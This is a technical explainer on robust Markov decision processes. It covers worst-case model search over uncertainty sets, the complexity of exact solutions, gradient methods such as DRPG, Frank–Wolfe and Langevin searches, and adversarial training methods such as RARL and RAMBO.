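*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that, without a special solver, each sweep with state-action rectangular L1 sets requires one linear program per state-action pair. A task with 100 states and 4 actions needs 400 programs with 100 variables each. A fast solver sorts the states by value only once per sweep, because the order is the same for every pair. After that, each pair takes about n steps for both L1 and L∞ balls, where n is the number of states.

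L2 balls limit the sum of squared changes in the probabilities. Wang and colleagues point out that these updates are convex programs but not linear ones. However, *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) computes them with a closed formula and uses a binary search for less common norms such as L5. For an L2 ball, the expected value falls by the radius times √(Σ (v(s′) − v̄)²), where v̄ is the plain average of the next-state values. In the example, the square root is 7.07, so a radius of 0.283 again lowers the expected value by 2. The formula is exact only if the shift doesn't make any probability negative.

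Another common choice is the set of distributions whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the fitted distribution P̂, Σ P(s′) ln(P(s′)/P̂(s′)), is at most ρ. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives the worst case:

P\*(s′) = P̂(s′) · exp(−v(s′)/τ) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and τ is the positive number that makes the divergence equal to ρ. This reweighting is called exponential tilting. The divergence rises as τ falls, so a one-dimensional search finds τ quickly. With ρ = 0.123 in the example, τ is about 8.2 and the worst-case probabilities are 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39. The expected value is again 4.5, but the opponent has spread the shift over all three states. If ρ is at least ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, the worst case puts all the probability on the worst state.

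Tilting only multiplies the fitted probabilities, so an outcome with a fitted probability of zero stays at zero however large ρ is. If the agent fits its model by counting, a KL set therefore excludes every outcome it has never seen after that action. An L1 ball allows such outcomes, so it is a better choice when the main worry is a rare disaster missing from the data.

### The cost of an exact solution

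Value iteration approaches the worst-case value but may never reach it. Robust policy iteration can find it exactly by calculating the worst-case value of the current policy, switching to the action with the best worst-case result in each state, and repeating until the policy stops changing.

*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) bounds the number of policy iteration rounds by counting the actions that the policy can no longer use. Each round shrinks the policy's distance from the optimal value by at least a factor γ. After enough rounds, the distance is too small for the policy to still contain the most harmful of its earlier actions, and that action never returns. The number of rounds needed to eliminate one action is the smallest k for which γᵏ < (1 − γ)/2, which is 29 for γ = 0.9 and 528 for γ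 = 0.99. With 100 states and 4 actions in each state, at most 300 actions can be suboptimal, so policy iteration finishes within 8,700 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 158,400 for γ = 0.99.

The other part of the computation is finding the worst-case value of each policy along the way. How long this takes depends on the shape of the sets. The best result is a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the size of the task, regardless of how many digits the probabilities have. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved the first such result for L∞ balls in January 2026. They also showed that the argument for an earlier claimed polynomial bound was faulty.

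In May 2026, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues added L1 balls to the cases that can be computed efficiently and proved that other norms are harder (*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*). *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) covers all polytopes (sets with flat sides). Zhong and Ye then reduced the number of operations needed for L1 and L∞ balls and extended the results to more shapes.

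The table shows how efficiently the worst-case model can be computed for state-action rectangular sets and a fixed discount factor. S is the number of states and A is the total number of state-action pairs. The last column is for 100 states with 4 actions each, with unknown constants set to 1.

| Shape of each set | Cost of an exact solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 balls, L∞ balls and other intervals | (A − S + 1)(S⁴ + AS) operations | 30 billion |
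| Weighted L1 balls, Wasserstein balls | (A − S + 1)(S⁷ + AS log S) operations | 30 quadrillion |
| Any polytope | Polynomial, but depends on the number of digits | – |
| Lp balls for whole p > 1, including L2 | At least as hard as comparing sums of p-th roots | – |

(A Wasserstein ball limits both how much probability moves and how far it moves between states.) These are upper bounds for the worst possible task and are a poor guide to typical running times.

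For p = 2, the last row refers to deciding whether a sum of square roots, such as √5 + √11 + √23, reaches a given whole number. Since 1976, nobody has found an algorithm guaranteed to do this in polynomial time, because the sum and the whole number can be extremely close. The difficulty concerns only exact answers, so an agent that needs the worst-case value to six decimal places can still use robust value iteration with L2 balls.

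Computing an exact solution can also be a problem for state-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and whole-number inputs in which the best policy chooses one action with probability √3 − 1 (about 0.73). No linear program with rational coefficients has this number as its only solution. For state-action rectangular polytopes, however, Zhong and Ye construct a single linear program whose solutions are exactly the optimal worst-case values and policies. The program's size is polynomial in the size of the task when the discount factor is fixed.

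### The equivalence with stochastic games

A stochastic game is a decision process in which two players' moves both affect the next state. A rectangular robust problem is such a game between the agent and the opponent, as Satia and Lave noted in 1973 in the first paper on the subject. If the set is state-action rectangular, the agent picks an action, then the opponent sees it and picks the next-state distribution. If the set is state-rectangular and convex, both move at the same time.

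The opponent in such a game may remember the past and act differently on each visit to a state, whereas in the max-min problem it must fix one model at the start. Grand-Clément explains that this difference does not change the value in discounted tasks, because the opponent has a best strategy that makes the same choice on every visit. A policy that is robust over a rectangular set therefore has the same worst-case guarantee even if the environment keeps changing within the set.

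The equivalence lets researchers apply algorithms for games to robust problems. When each U(s, a) is a polytope, the opponent only needs to consider its corners, because a linear function reaches its minimum over a polytope at a corner. *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2023) uses this fact to turn the robust problem into a finite game, in time proportional to the size of the problem and the number of corners.

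The number of corners can be very large. With 20 possible next states, an L1 ball small enough to keep all the probabilities positive has 380 corners, because the opponent chooses one state to lose probability and another to gain it. A small L∞ ball has 184,756, because the opponent chooses which 10 of the 20 states gain probability. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues give this growth in the number of corners as one of their two reasons for rejecting the earlier claim about L∞ balls. Their own method uses sorting instead of enumerating the corners.

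*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that robust problems with polytopes are at least as hard as simple stochastic games, which have no known polynomial-time algorithm. This is consistent with the table because the table treats the discount factor γ as fixed. As γ approaches 1, the upper bound on the number of policy iteration rounds grows to infinity.

### Why links between states make the search hard

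Finding the worst-case model is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even when the policy is fixed and the set is convex. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem. This is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a round trip through n towns joined by one-way roads can visit every town exactly once.

The proof turns the map into a robust decision process. Each town is a state, and the agent's only action is to follow a road chosen at random. The agent starts in its home town and receives a reward of 1 at every step it spends there. The opponent sets the probability of each road. As usual, the probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, but in this uncertainty set, so must the probabilities of the roads into each town.

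The opponent tries to keep the agent away from home, but the rule about incoming roads makes the agent spend equal time in every town it keeps visiting, so it returns home at least once every n steps on average. By Jensen's inequality, irregular return times give a higher discounted reward than regular ones with the same average. The policy's value therefore can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches this bound only if the agent comes home after exactly n steps every time, which requires a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

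With 5 towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case value is 2.44 if a round trip exists and higher if none does. Any fast method for finding exact worst-case values would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

The agent has no decisions to make in this example, so the difficulty comes entirely from the rule about incoming roads, which links the towns. Without that rule, the set is rectangular. The opponent can then send the agent into any loop that avoids home, and robust value iteration finds the worst case easily.

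Some linked sets are easy, though. Suppose the same unknown distribution gives the next state after every action in every state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the distribution with the lowest average next-state value is the worst one for every state and action, so replacing the set with a rectangular one doesn't change any policy's worst-case value. But if the reward also depends on the next state, the search is NP-hard, as Grand-Clément proved with ChatGPT's help. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) identifies exactly which linked sets we can replace this way.

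### CPPO's shared budget

CPPO gives the opponent one budget, ξ, to share among all states. If w(s, a) is the fraction of the data that comes from action a in state s, the limit is

Σ w(s, a) · TV(P(s, a), P̂(s, a))² ≤ ξ

where TV is the total variation distance and the sum runs over all state-action pairs. This set isn't rectangular. In the earlier example, the budget allowed the lowest rate for action A or for action B, but not for both. If A and B belong to different states, a rectangular set would have to allow both at once.

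Whether the exact search is feasible for CPPO's set remains open. The NP-hardness proof doesn't show that this set is hard, because the proof uses a set with a separate constraint for every town and many missing roads, while CPPO has a single constraint on the total distance. The algorithms for rectangular sets don't apply to CPPO's set either.

One approach is to divide the budget among the state-action pairs in advance. Each pair's set is then an L1 ball and the whole set is rectangular, so robust value iteration finds the worst case for that division. The remaining problem is to find the most harmful division. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this idea to derive a method for evaluating policies when the set has a single Lp limit on all transitions. Such sets closely resemble CPPO's.

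Finding the most harmful division of the budget isn't a convex problem. Suppose a task again requires two steps in different states to succeed. The fitted success rate is 1 for both, the data are divided equally, and the budget allows either rate to fall by 0.8 if the other stays at 1. Splitting the budget evenly lowers both rates to 0.43, which gives a value of 0.189. The minimum is 0.18, with one rate at 0.24 and the other at 0.76. Either step can have the lower rate, so there are two separate minima, with slightly higher values between them. In a larger task with less symmetry, a local search could stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest. Nonconvexity makes the search harder but doesn't prove that the problem is NP-hard.

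The problem is easier to solve when the budget instead limits the number of states in which the opponent can change the probabilities, as in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, 2012). The agent can solve this version exactly by adding the number of changes so far to the state. With at most 3 changes, a task with 100 states becomes one with 400. Newer work extends the method to "k-rectangular" sets, where the opponent's past choices can leave at most k different sets of future options. The number of states then grows at most k-fold.

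Using this method for CPPO faces two obstacles. First, the remaining budget can be any number between 0 and ξ, so the opponent's future options can take infinitely many forms. Rounding the budget to, say, 50 levels would avoid this but lose some accuracy. Second, as Grand-Clément stresses, the method assumes that the agent can see which probabilities the opponent has chosen so far. A real agent sees only the next state, and a single transition is rarely enough to infer the probabilities behind it.

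### The price of forcing rectangularity

A designer can always enlarge a linked set until it is rectangular. The three-line proof from the previous section still works, but the guarantee is weaker because a good policy's worst-case value may now be much further below its true value.

The enlarged set lets the opponent do the most damage in every state at once. In the two-step example, both success rates could fall to 0.2, which lowers the worst-case value from 0.18 to 0.04. The gap grows with the number of states. Suppose a task succeeds only if 100 steps, each in a different state, all succeed. Every step has a fitted success rate of 1 and the same amount of data, and ξ is 0.0001. With the shared budget, the opponent's best choice is to lower every rate to 0.99, so the task's worst-case success rate is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the smallest rectangular set that contains all of these models,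 every rate can fall to 0.9, and the worst case is about 0.003%.

A better option is to design a rectangular set from the start and base the limit for each state-action pair only on that pair's data. For example, if each rate in the 100-step task could fall by 0.02, the worst-case success rate would be 13%. Even this is usually too pessimistic, because 100 estimates made from separate data are very unlikely to all be wrong by the maximum amount in the harmful direction.

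The excess pessimism from a rectangular set is therefore small when a policy's success depends on few uncertain states, and it grows with their number. For a small task with plenty of data in each state, a rectangular set is a sensible choice because the search is exact and fast. Robot control tasks rarely meet these conditions. Their states are continuous, so the agent can't sweep through all of them. A neural network's predictions in different states also can't be changed independently, because changing one weight alters many of them. Most practical methods for these tasks use gradients to search for a harmful model and accept an approximate answer.

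## How does projected gradient descent find the worst-case model?

Projected gradient descent starts from the fitted model and changes all its transition probabilities slightly, in the direction that lowers the policy's value fastest. If the result lies outside the uncertainty set, the search moves it back to the nearest model inside. Repeating these steps gives models that are worse and worse for the policy. Wang and colleagues use this search as the inner loop of Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient (DRPG). The outer loop improves the policy against the worst-case model from the inner loop.

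An earlier gradient method worked only for contamination sets, in which the opponent takes over with probability R at each step and can then send the agent anywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy for such a set is the best policy for the fitted model with the discount factor cut from γ to γ(1 − R). The opponent always picks the worst state, whatever the agent did, so the threat doesn't change which action is best. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the reduced discount factor is 0.891. DRPG works for the more useful sets from the previous section, such as L1 balls.

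### The gradient of the value

The search needs to know how much the policy's value changes when one transition probability changes. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for this slope:

slope for P(s′|s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a|s) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

Here d(s) is the visit frequency, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s under the current model, and v(s′) is the value of the next state under that model. A transition therefore matters more if the policy often visits the state, often takes the action there, and the next state has a high value.

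Suppose γ is 0.9, the policy spends 10% of its time in a state, and it takes a certain action there 25% of the time for an immediate reward of 0. The slope for a possible next state worth 10 is 10 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the slope for one worth 0 is 0. Moving 0.01 of probability from the first next state to the second lowers the policy's value by about 0.0225.

### The inner loop

Each inner step multiplies the slopes by a step size and subtracts the result from the current probabilities. It then projects the new probabilities onto the uncertainty set by finding the closest allowed model. For a rectangular set, the projection splits into a separate small problem for each state or state-action pair.

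The earlier example has next-state values of 10, 5 and 0, fitted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an L1 ball of radius 0.4 as the set. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the values stay fixed and serve as the slopes, and the step size is 0.02.

1. The first step subtracts 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which leaves 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. These add up to only 0.7, so the projection adds 0.1 to each and gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The expected next-state value falls from 6.5 to 5.5.
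2. The second step gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), with an expected value of 4.5. This model is on the edge of the ball.
3. A third step would lead to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which is outside the ball. The projection moves it back to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), so the search has finished.

This is the same worst case that the sorting rule found directly. In a full task, the values change whenever the model changes, so the agent has to recalculate them at every step, for example by solving one linear equation per state.

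The last line of the published inner algorithm contains a misprint. It returns the visited model with the minimum cost, but the guarantee needs the one with the maximum, because Wang and colleagues write in terms of costs and their opponent tries to maximise them. Implemented as printed, the algorithm would return the least harmful model visited, which in the example is the fitted model the search started from. With the step size in their theorem, the cost never falls from one step to the next, so returning the last model also works.

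### Why the search doesn't stop too early

Because a policy's value isn't a convex function of the model, a downhill search could in principle miss the worst case. Wang and colleagues rule this out for convex rectangular sets by proving a property called gradient dominance. In terms of rewards, it says that for every model M in U

V(π, M) − (lowest value of π in U) ≤ D/(1 − γ) · (largest fall in value that the slopes at M predict for a move to another model in U)

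If the slopes predict no further fall, the right side is 0, so M must already be the worst-case model. The mismatch constant D is the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state to how often runs start there. If some policy can spend 20% of its time in a state where 1% of runs start, D is at least 20.

The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference in value between the current model and the worst-case model. This difference is the sum of the one-step harm in each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state under the *worst-case* model. The decrease in value predicted by the gradient is a similar sum, weighted by how often the policy visits each state under the *current* model. In a rectangular set, the opponent can choose the most harmful change in each state separately, and this harm is never negative because making no change is always allowed. Replacing the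 current model's weights with the worst-case model's weights therefore multiplies the sum by at most the largest ratio of the new weights to the old, which is at most D/(1 − γ).

The published proof needs a small repair because one step assumes that the worst-case model looks harmful in every state when judged by current values, which isn't always true. Suppose the current model sends the agent to state A, worth 5, and state B is worth 6. The worst-case model might make B worth only 1 and send the agent there, but by current values the move looks like an improvement. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) avoids the problem by comparing the current model with the most harmful change in each state instead.

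The example also shows why runs must have some chance of starting in each state. The search has to lower B's value before it gains anything by sending the agent there. If the policy never visits B under the current model, the slopes at B are 0, so the search never makes B worse.

Gradient dominance can fail when a set links states. Suppose a task succeeds only if two steps both succeed, the first with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x, where x is unknown but lies between 0.1 and 0.8. The set of possible models is convex but not rectangular. The task's success rate is x(1 − x), which is lowest, at 0.09, when x = 0.1. But a search that starts at x = 0.6 moves up to 0.8 and stops there, with a success rate of 0.16, because to reach x = 0.1 it would first have to pass through models with higher success rates.

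The error can be much smaller. In the earlier two-step example with CPPO's shared budget, a search that starts at the fitted model lowers both success rates equally and stops at a value of 0.189, while the true minimum is 0.18.

### The outer loop

Once the inner loop has found a harmful model, DRPG holds it fixed and takes one ordinary policy gradient step. The slope for the probability of action a in state s is d(s) q(s, a)/(1 − γ), where q(s, a) is the value of taking the action and then following the policy. DRPG moves the action probabilities up these slopes and projects them so that they add up to 1 in each state.

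The lamp switch from the previous section, where "up" works with an unknown probability p and "down" with probability 1 − p, shows how the loops interact. If the policy chooses "up" 80% of the time, the worst case is p = 0, and the lamp turns on 20% of the time. The slope is 0 for "up" and 1 for "down", so with a step size of 0.1, the policy moves to 75% "up". After six steps in total, it reaches 50%, the best policy.

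The worst-case value has a kink where the policy chooses "up" 50% of the time. Below 50%, the worst case is p = 1 and the policy should choose "up" more often. Above 50%, the opposite holds. With a fixed step size, the policy can therefore keep moving between 50% and 45%. The theory uses a step size proportional to 1/√T for T policy updates, and analyses a smoothed version of the worst-case value called the Moreau envelope.

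If the policy and the model each took one small step at a time, they could oscillate around the best policy without converging, because each step would be based on an outdated version of the other. Wang and colleagues note that such single-loop methods are fast but prone to oscillation, and they chose the double loop for its simplicity and stability.

### How far the policy guarantee extends

Wang and colleagues make too strong a claim when they state that the outer loop reaches the best policy for any compact set, rectangular or not, as long as the inner search is accurate enough. A set of only two models is a counterexample. Suppose a robot takes a shortcut in one room with probability x and in another with probability y. Under the first model, shortcuts help and the value is 0.5x + 0.3y. Under the second, taking both shortcuts wrecks the robot, and the value is 0.6(1 − xy).

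At x = 0.27 and y = 1, both models give a value of about 0.436, and every small change to the policy lowers at least one of the two values. DRPG would stay there, even though the policy with x = 1 and y = 0.11 has a higher worst-case value of 0.533. The inner search only has to compare two numbers here, so a better inner loop wouldn't help.

The published proof makes an error when it combines the gradients of several worst-case models. It multiplies both sides of an inequality by negative numbers without reversing the inequality. The conclusion still holds for convex rectangular sets. For these sets, all the worst-case models for a policy give the same value in every state, and the opponent can blend them, state by state, into a single worst-case model. If the outer loop finds no direction that improves the policy, the policy is already optimal for that blended model, so no other policy can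 have a higher worst-case value.

Li and colleagues object to a different step, which assumes that each policy has a finite number of worst-case models. The lamp example violates this assumption, because every p is equally bad for a policy that tosses a fair coin. This is easy to fix, because by Carathéodory's theorem any average of gradients in n dimensions equals an average of at most n + 1 of them, so the proof needs only finitely many. Their own proof for non-rectangular sets relies on finding one worst-case model whose policy gradient is small, and the two-room example has no such model. They study continuous sets, so the example doesn't refute their theorem, but the theorem's global guarantee needs a more careful proof.

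### How many steps the theory allows

To bring the inner search within ε of the true worst case, Wang and colleagues prove that this many steps are enough:

32 γ S³ A D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

where S is the number of states and A is now the number of actions in each state. (Their proof actually gives 64 instead of 32.) Halving the error takes four times as many steps, and doubling the number of states takes eight times as many.

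For a task with 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and D = 1 (the lowest possible D), the bound is about 10¹³ gradient steps. Robust value iteration needs at most 44 sweeps to estimate the worst-case value to the same accuracy, and at most 72 to find a model whose value is that close to the worst case. A sweep isn't much more work than a gradient step, since both solve 40 small problems.

The bound is so large partly because the theorem uses a tiny step size, about 0.0000056 in this task. Even for a next state with the highest possible value, a typical probability changes by only about one part in 70,000 per step. A larger step size often works in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

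The outer loop needs a number of policy updates proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many updates. In the same task, even with the best step size, the theorem's upper bound is about 10²⁶ updates, each with its own inner search. The bound shows that the method eventually works but gives almost no information about its running time.

### The tolerance schedule

DRPG solves the inner problem approximately, allowing an error of ε₀ at first and shrinking the tolerance by at least a factor of γ at each update. This saves computation early on, when the policy is still poor and an approximate worst case is good enough to choose the direction of the policy update.

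The saving doesn't last, because the tolerance ε is multiplied by γ at each policy update. The inner bound is proportional to 1/ε², so each update multiplies it by 1/γ², which is about 1.23 for γ = 0.9. After 200 updates, the bound has grown by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁸.

The proof also works with a looser schedule. It depends only on the sum of the tolerances, which can grow as fast as √T without changing the 1/ε⁴ rate. A tolerance proportional to 1/√t at update t meets this condition, and the inner bound then grows only 200-fold over 200 updates. Li and colleagues use a constant tolerance proportional to 1/√T, which also works. With either choice, the last inner searches need an accuracy of order ε², so the bound on the total number of inner steps is proportional to 1/ε⁸.

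The schedule also affects which policy DRPG returns. The algorithm keeps the policy with the best score, but early scores come from searches with a loose tolerance, which may have missed the worst model. A mediocre early policy could therefore beat a better one found later. Re-evaluating the leading policies with the final tolerance before choosing one would be safer.

### Faster inner searches

Li and colleagues replace the projection with a Frank–Wolfe step. The search uses the current slopes to predict which model in U is worst, then moves part of the way towards it. In the hand-worked example, the predicted model is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and moving halfway gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the same first step as before. For rectangular sets, their bound lacks the factor S³A, which reduces the number of steps in the 10-state task from about 10¹³ to 26 billion.

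They compared the two searches on Garnet problems, which are randomly generated decision processes, with 10 actions and γ = 0.6. The times are averages over 20 problems for evaluating a single policy:

| States | DRPG's inner loop | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 200 | 427 seconds | 209 seconds |
| 300 | 1,887 seconds | 697 seconds |
| 400 | 5,328 seconds | 1,120 seconds |

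Even with 100 states, DRPG would have needed more than 10¹⁸ steps to meet its guarantee, so Li and colleagues stopped its search when the value changed by less than 0.00002 per step. Its estimates still differed from Frank–Wolfe's by at most 2.5%. However, the tolerance they report for Frank–Wolfe in the 100-state problems is 2.5, while the guarantee requires about 0.00002. If 2.5 isn't a misprint, Frank–Wolfe may have been faster partly because it stopped early.

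Li and colleagues mention a later result that improves the theory much more. It shows that gradient methods for this inner problem can converge linearly, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 then takes a fixed number of extra steps, whereas under the 1/ε² bound, reaching 0.001 takes 10,000 times as many steps as reaching 0.1.

*ADARL* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the nested search by training a policy on models drawn at random from around the fitted one. It also adjusts the policy's complexity to suit the task. Drawing models at random takes little compute, but all of the models drawn may be much milder than the worst case.

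### DRPG's own experiments

Wang and colleagues tested DRPG on Garnet problems of several sizes, with 50 random problems for each setting and L1 sets of both rectangular kinds. Within 200 policy updates, the gap between DRPG's value and the exact value from robust value iteration fell towards zero in every setting, although the theorem's bound for these problems is vastly more updates.

These results are good evidence that DRPG works as intended on small rectangular problems. They don't give a reason to prefer it to the exact method there, because the exact method solved the same problems to provide the comparison, and the results report error per update rather than running time.

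A second experiment used an inventory problem in which a retailer decides how much stock to order without knowing the demand exactly. It had eight states, three actions and γ = 0.95, with costs drawn at random. DRPG's policy did much better in the worst case than the policy from an ordinary policy gradient method, which treated the fitted model as correct. But Wang and colleagues measured the worst case over the same set of models that DRPG trained against, so the other policy was almost certain to do worse. They didn't compare DRPG with another robust method on this problem.

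### Describing the model with fewer numbers

The inventory experiment used a shorter description of the model. A full model has one probability for every state, action and next state. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000 numbers, and the inner loop updates all of them at every step. Wang and colleagues replace them with

P(s′|s, a) = P̂(s′|s, a) · exp(θ·φ(s′)/λ(s, a)) / Z

where P̂ is the fitted model, φ(s′) is a short list of features of the next state, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The opponent chooses the weights θ, which all states share, and one positive number λ(s, a) for each state-action pair. With two features, the 100-state task needs 402 numbers.

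The formula comes from the exponential tilting that gives the worst case for KL sets. In the earlier example, if the only feature is the next state's value, θ = −1 and λ = 8.2 give the same worst-case probabilities as before. With other features, θ·φ(s′) is a rough estimate of how bad each next state is, so the features limit how close the opponent can get to the true worst case.

With this form, the agent can estimate the gradient from simulated runs without listing every possible next state. For each transition, it takes the difference between the next state's features and their average, and weights it by the reward and the discounted value that follow.

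But the guarantee for the inner loop no longer applies. The shared weights θ link all the states, so the set isn't rectangular, and the probabilities are no longer linear in the numbers the opponent controls. The search may therefore stop at a model that isn't the worst one. Training a neural network as the opponent raises the same problem on a larger scale.

### Repeated play with low regret

*Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (Guha, 2023) treats the search as a game that two players repeat many times. In each round, the first player chooses a policy, and the second sees it and chooses a harmful model. Both use learning rules with low regret. A player's average regret is how much better it would have done per round by always making the single choice that was best in hindsight.

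Guha proves that the loss is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. If the average regret is 0.03 for the policy player and 0.02 for the model player, the collection of policies has a worst-case value within 0.05 of the best possible. This guarantee is for the average over all rounds, so the agent should pick one of the policies at random before it starts instead of using the last one. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. A round can include a full search for the worst-case model, so the number of rounds isn't directly comparable with the number of gradient steps in DRPG.

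The method's main attraction is that either player can use any low-regret rule. Guha states that the uncertainty set only has to be convex, not rectangular, and uses projected gradient descent to find the worst-case model in each round. The example with success rate x(1 − x) contradicts the claim that convexity is enough, because its set is convex but the search can stop at 0.16 when the minimum is 0.09. The guarantee holds if another method finds the true worst case, or if the set is also rectangular. Guha's experiments agree with the predicted rate, but they only use a small grid world.

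### Searching sets that link states

Li and colleagues designed two methods for convex sets that aren't rectangular, such as CPPO's. The cheaper one is the Frank–Wolfe search. On a linked set it may stop too early, but they prove a limit on how far it can be from the true minimum:

error ≤ C_d · (2ε + N)

Here ε is the tolerance of the search, and C_d is the largest ratio between a state's visit frequencies under two models. N measures how far the set U is from being rectangular. It is the additional fall in value, predicted from the slopes, if the opponent could choose from the smallest rectangular set containing U. If U is rectangular, N is 0. When the search stops at x = 0.8 in the example above, N is 0.14 and the actual error is 0.07.

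The limit is useful only when the set is nearly rectangular. In the earlier task with 100 uncertain steps and a shared budget, N is about 3.3. The success rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee would hold for any answer, although the search happens to find the right one.

The second method, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each gradient step so that the search can escape from a false minimum:

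new ξ = the point of the set nearest to ξ − (step size) · gradient + noise

The vector ξ contains the model's free parameters. A constant β controls the noise, which is weaker when β is larger. After enough steps, the search visits each model with a probability density roughly proportional to exp(−β · V), so it spends most of its time near the worst models.

β is hard to choose because a small β adds enough noise to make the result imprecise, while a large β adds so little that the search can get stuck. In the example, with β = 50, the density at the true worst case, x = 0.1, is about 33 times the density at x = 0.8. To get there from 0.8, the search has to cross a barrier at x = 0.5, where the success rate is 0.09 higher than at 0.8. The time this takes grows roughly as exp(0.09β), which is about 90 for β = 50 and 1.8 million for β = 160.

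Li and colleagues prove that this method finds the worst-case model to any accuracy, but their bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of free parameters. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for such sets, so a fast general guarantee was unlikely. A full model with 25 states and 4 actions has 2,400 free parameters, which makes the bound too large to be useful in practice.

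The Langevin search did better in experiments than its bound suggests. On a grid world of that size, Li and colleagues ran it 20 times, for only 100 steps each, and compared it with Frank–Wolfe. It found more harmful models for small linked sets, while for larger ones, which are closer to rectangular, the two methods' results agreed. It was also faster, averaging 310 to 429 seconds, compared with 499 to 1,950 for Frank–Wolfe. On grids with only four cells, it found worst-case costs up to 80% higher than Frank–Wolfe did, so Frank–Wolfe can miss much more harmful models.

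They also used it as the inner loop of a complete method, which they tested on a ten-state machine repair problem. When the model had five unknown parameters, the resulting policies cost about 6.0 in the true environment, close to the best possible cost of 5.98. An older method for linked sets came within 0.5% of this result. Forcing the set to be rectangular produced much worse policies, which cost up to 30% more than the older method's with a state-rectangular set and up to 60% more with a state-action rectangular one. For small models with a few unknown parameters, an approximate search over the right set can therefore be better than an exact search over a set that is too large.

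## How can a neural network model be trained as the policy's opponent?

To make a neural network model the policy's opponent, training alternates between updating the policy to raise its value in the current model and updating the model to lower that value. The model must also keep predicting the recorded data well, or it would drift towards a disastrous environment that the data rule out. RAMBO (Robust Adversarial Model-Based Offline RL), by Rigter and colleagues, is the best-known method of this kind.

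### An adversary in a simulator

The alternating updates come from online reinforcement learning. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together in a physics simulator. The protagonist controlled a robot, while the adversary pushed on parts of the robot, such as its feet, and received the negative of the protagonist's reward. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that many modelling errors act like extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than expected pulls backwards on the robot's feet, so a policy that withstands harmful pushes should also cope with the wrong friction.

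The algorithm trains one player for a while with the other held fixed, then switches their roles. The adversary learns to suit its pushes to the situation. For example, when a cart balancing a pole moves quickly with the pole upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the pole falls unless the cart speeds up further. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

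With no adversary present, the best adversarially trained policy for a two-legged walker scored a reward of 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training. For a one-legged hopper, the two methods scored almost the same (3,590 with adversarial training and 3,614 with ordinary training). The adversarially trained policies also performed better when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed after training.

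A limit on the adversary's force replaces the uncertainty set. Pinto and colleagues warn that learning becomes unstable if the limit is too high, and that in the extreme case no policy can succeed. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the adversary learns faster than the protagonist and applies overly aggressive disturbances.

### The model gradient

An offline agent's only simulator is its learned model, so Rigter and colleagues train that model as the adversary instead of using a second policy. The model generates the next state and reward after every action, so changing these outputs can lower the policy's return.

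To find the most harmful change, the agent needs to know how the policy's value depends on the network's weights. The value of a state is

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Σ P(s′, r|s, a) · [r + γV(s′)]

where P is the probability that the network gives to a next state and reward, and the inner sum runs over both. Changing a weight affects V(s) in two ways. It changes the probabilities at this step, and it changes V(s′), the value of what follows. But V(s′) obeys the same equation, so its change again splits into an effect on the next step's probabilities and an effect on later values. Following this chain through all future steps gives

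slope of V = Σₛ d(s) · Σₐ π(a|s) · Σ [r + γV(s′)] · slope of P(s′, r|s, a)

where d(s) is now the expected discounted number of visits to state s. This is DRPG's formula again, with the network's weights in place of a table of probabilities.

A robot's next state can take infinitely many values, so the agent can't calculate the inner sum directly. But the slope of P equals P times the slope of ln P, which turns the sum into an average that simulated runs can estimate. Up to a constant factor,

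slope of V = average over simulated transitions of [r + γV(s′)] · slope of ln P(s′, r|s, a)

Rigter and colleagues call this the model gradient. Moving the weights against it makes good outcomes less likely.

### The advantage term

In practice, RAMBO replaces r + γV(s′) with the advantage r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the model's average value for taking action a in state s. The advantage measures how much better or worse an outcome was than that average. Subtracting Q doesn't change the expected gradient, because Q doesn't depend on the outcome and the probabilities of all outcomes always add to 1.

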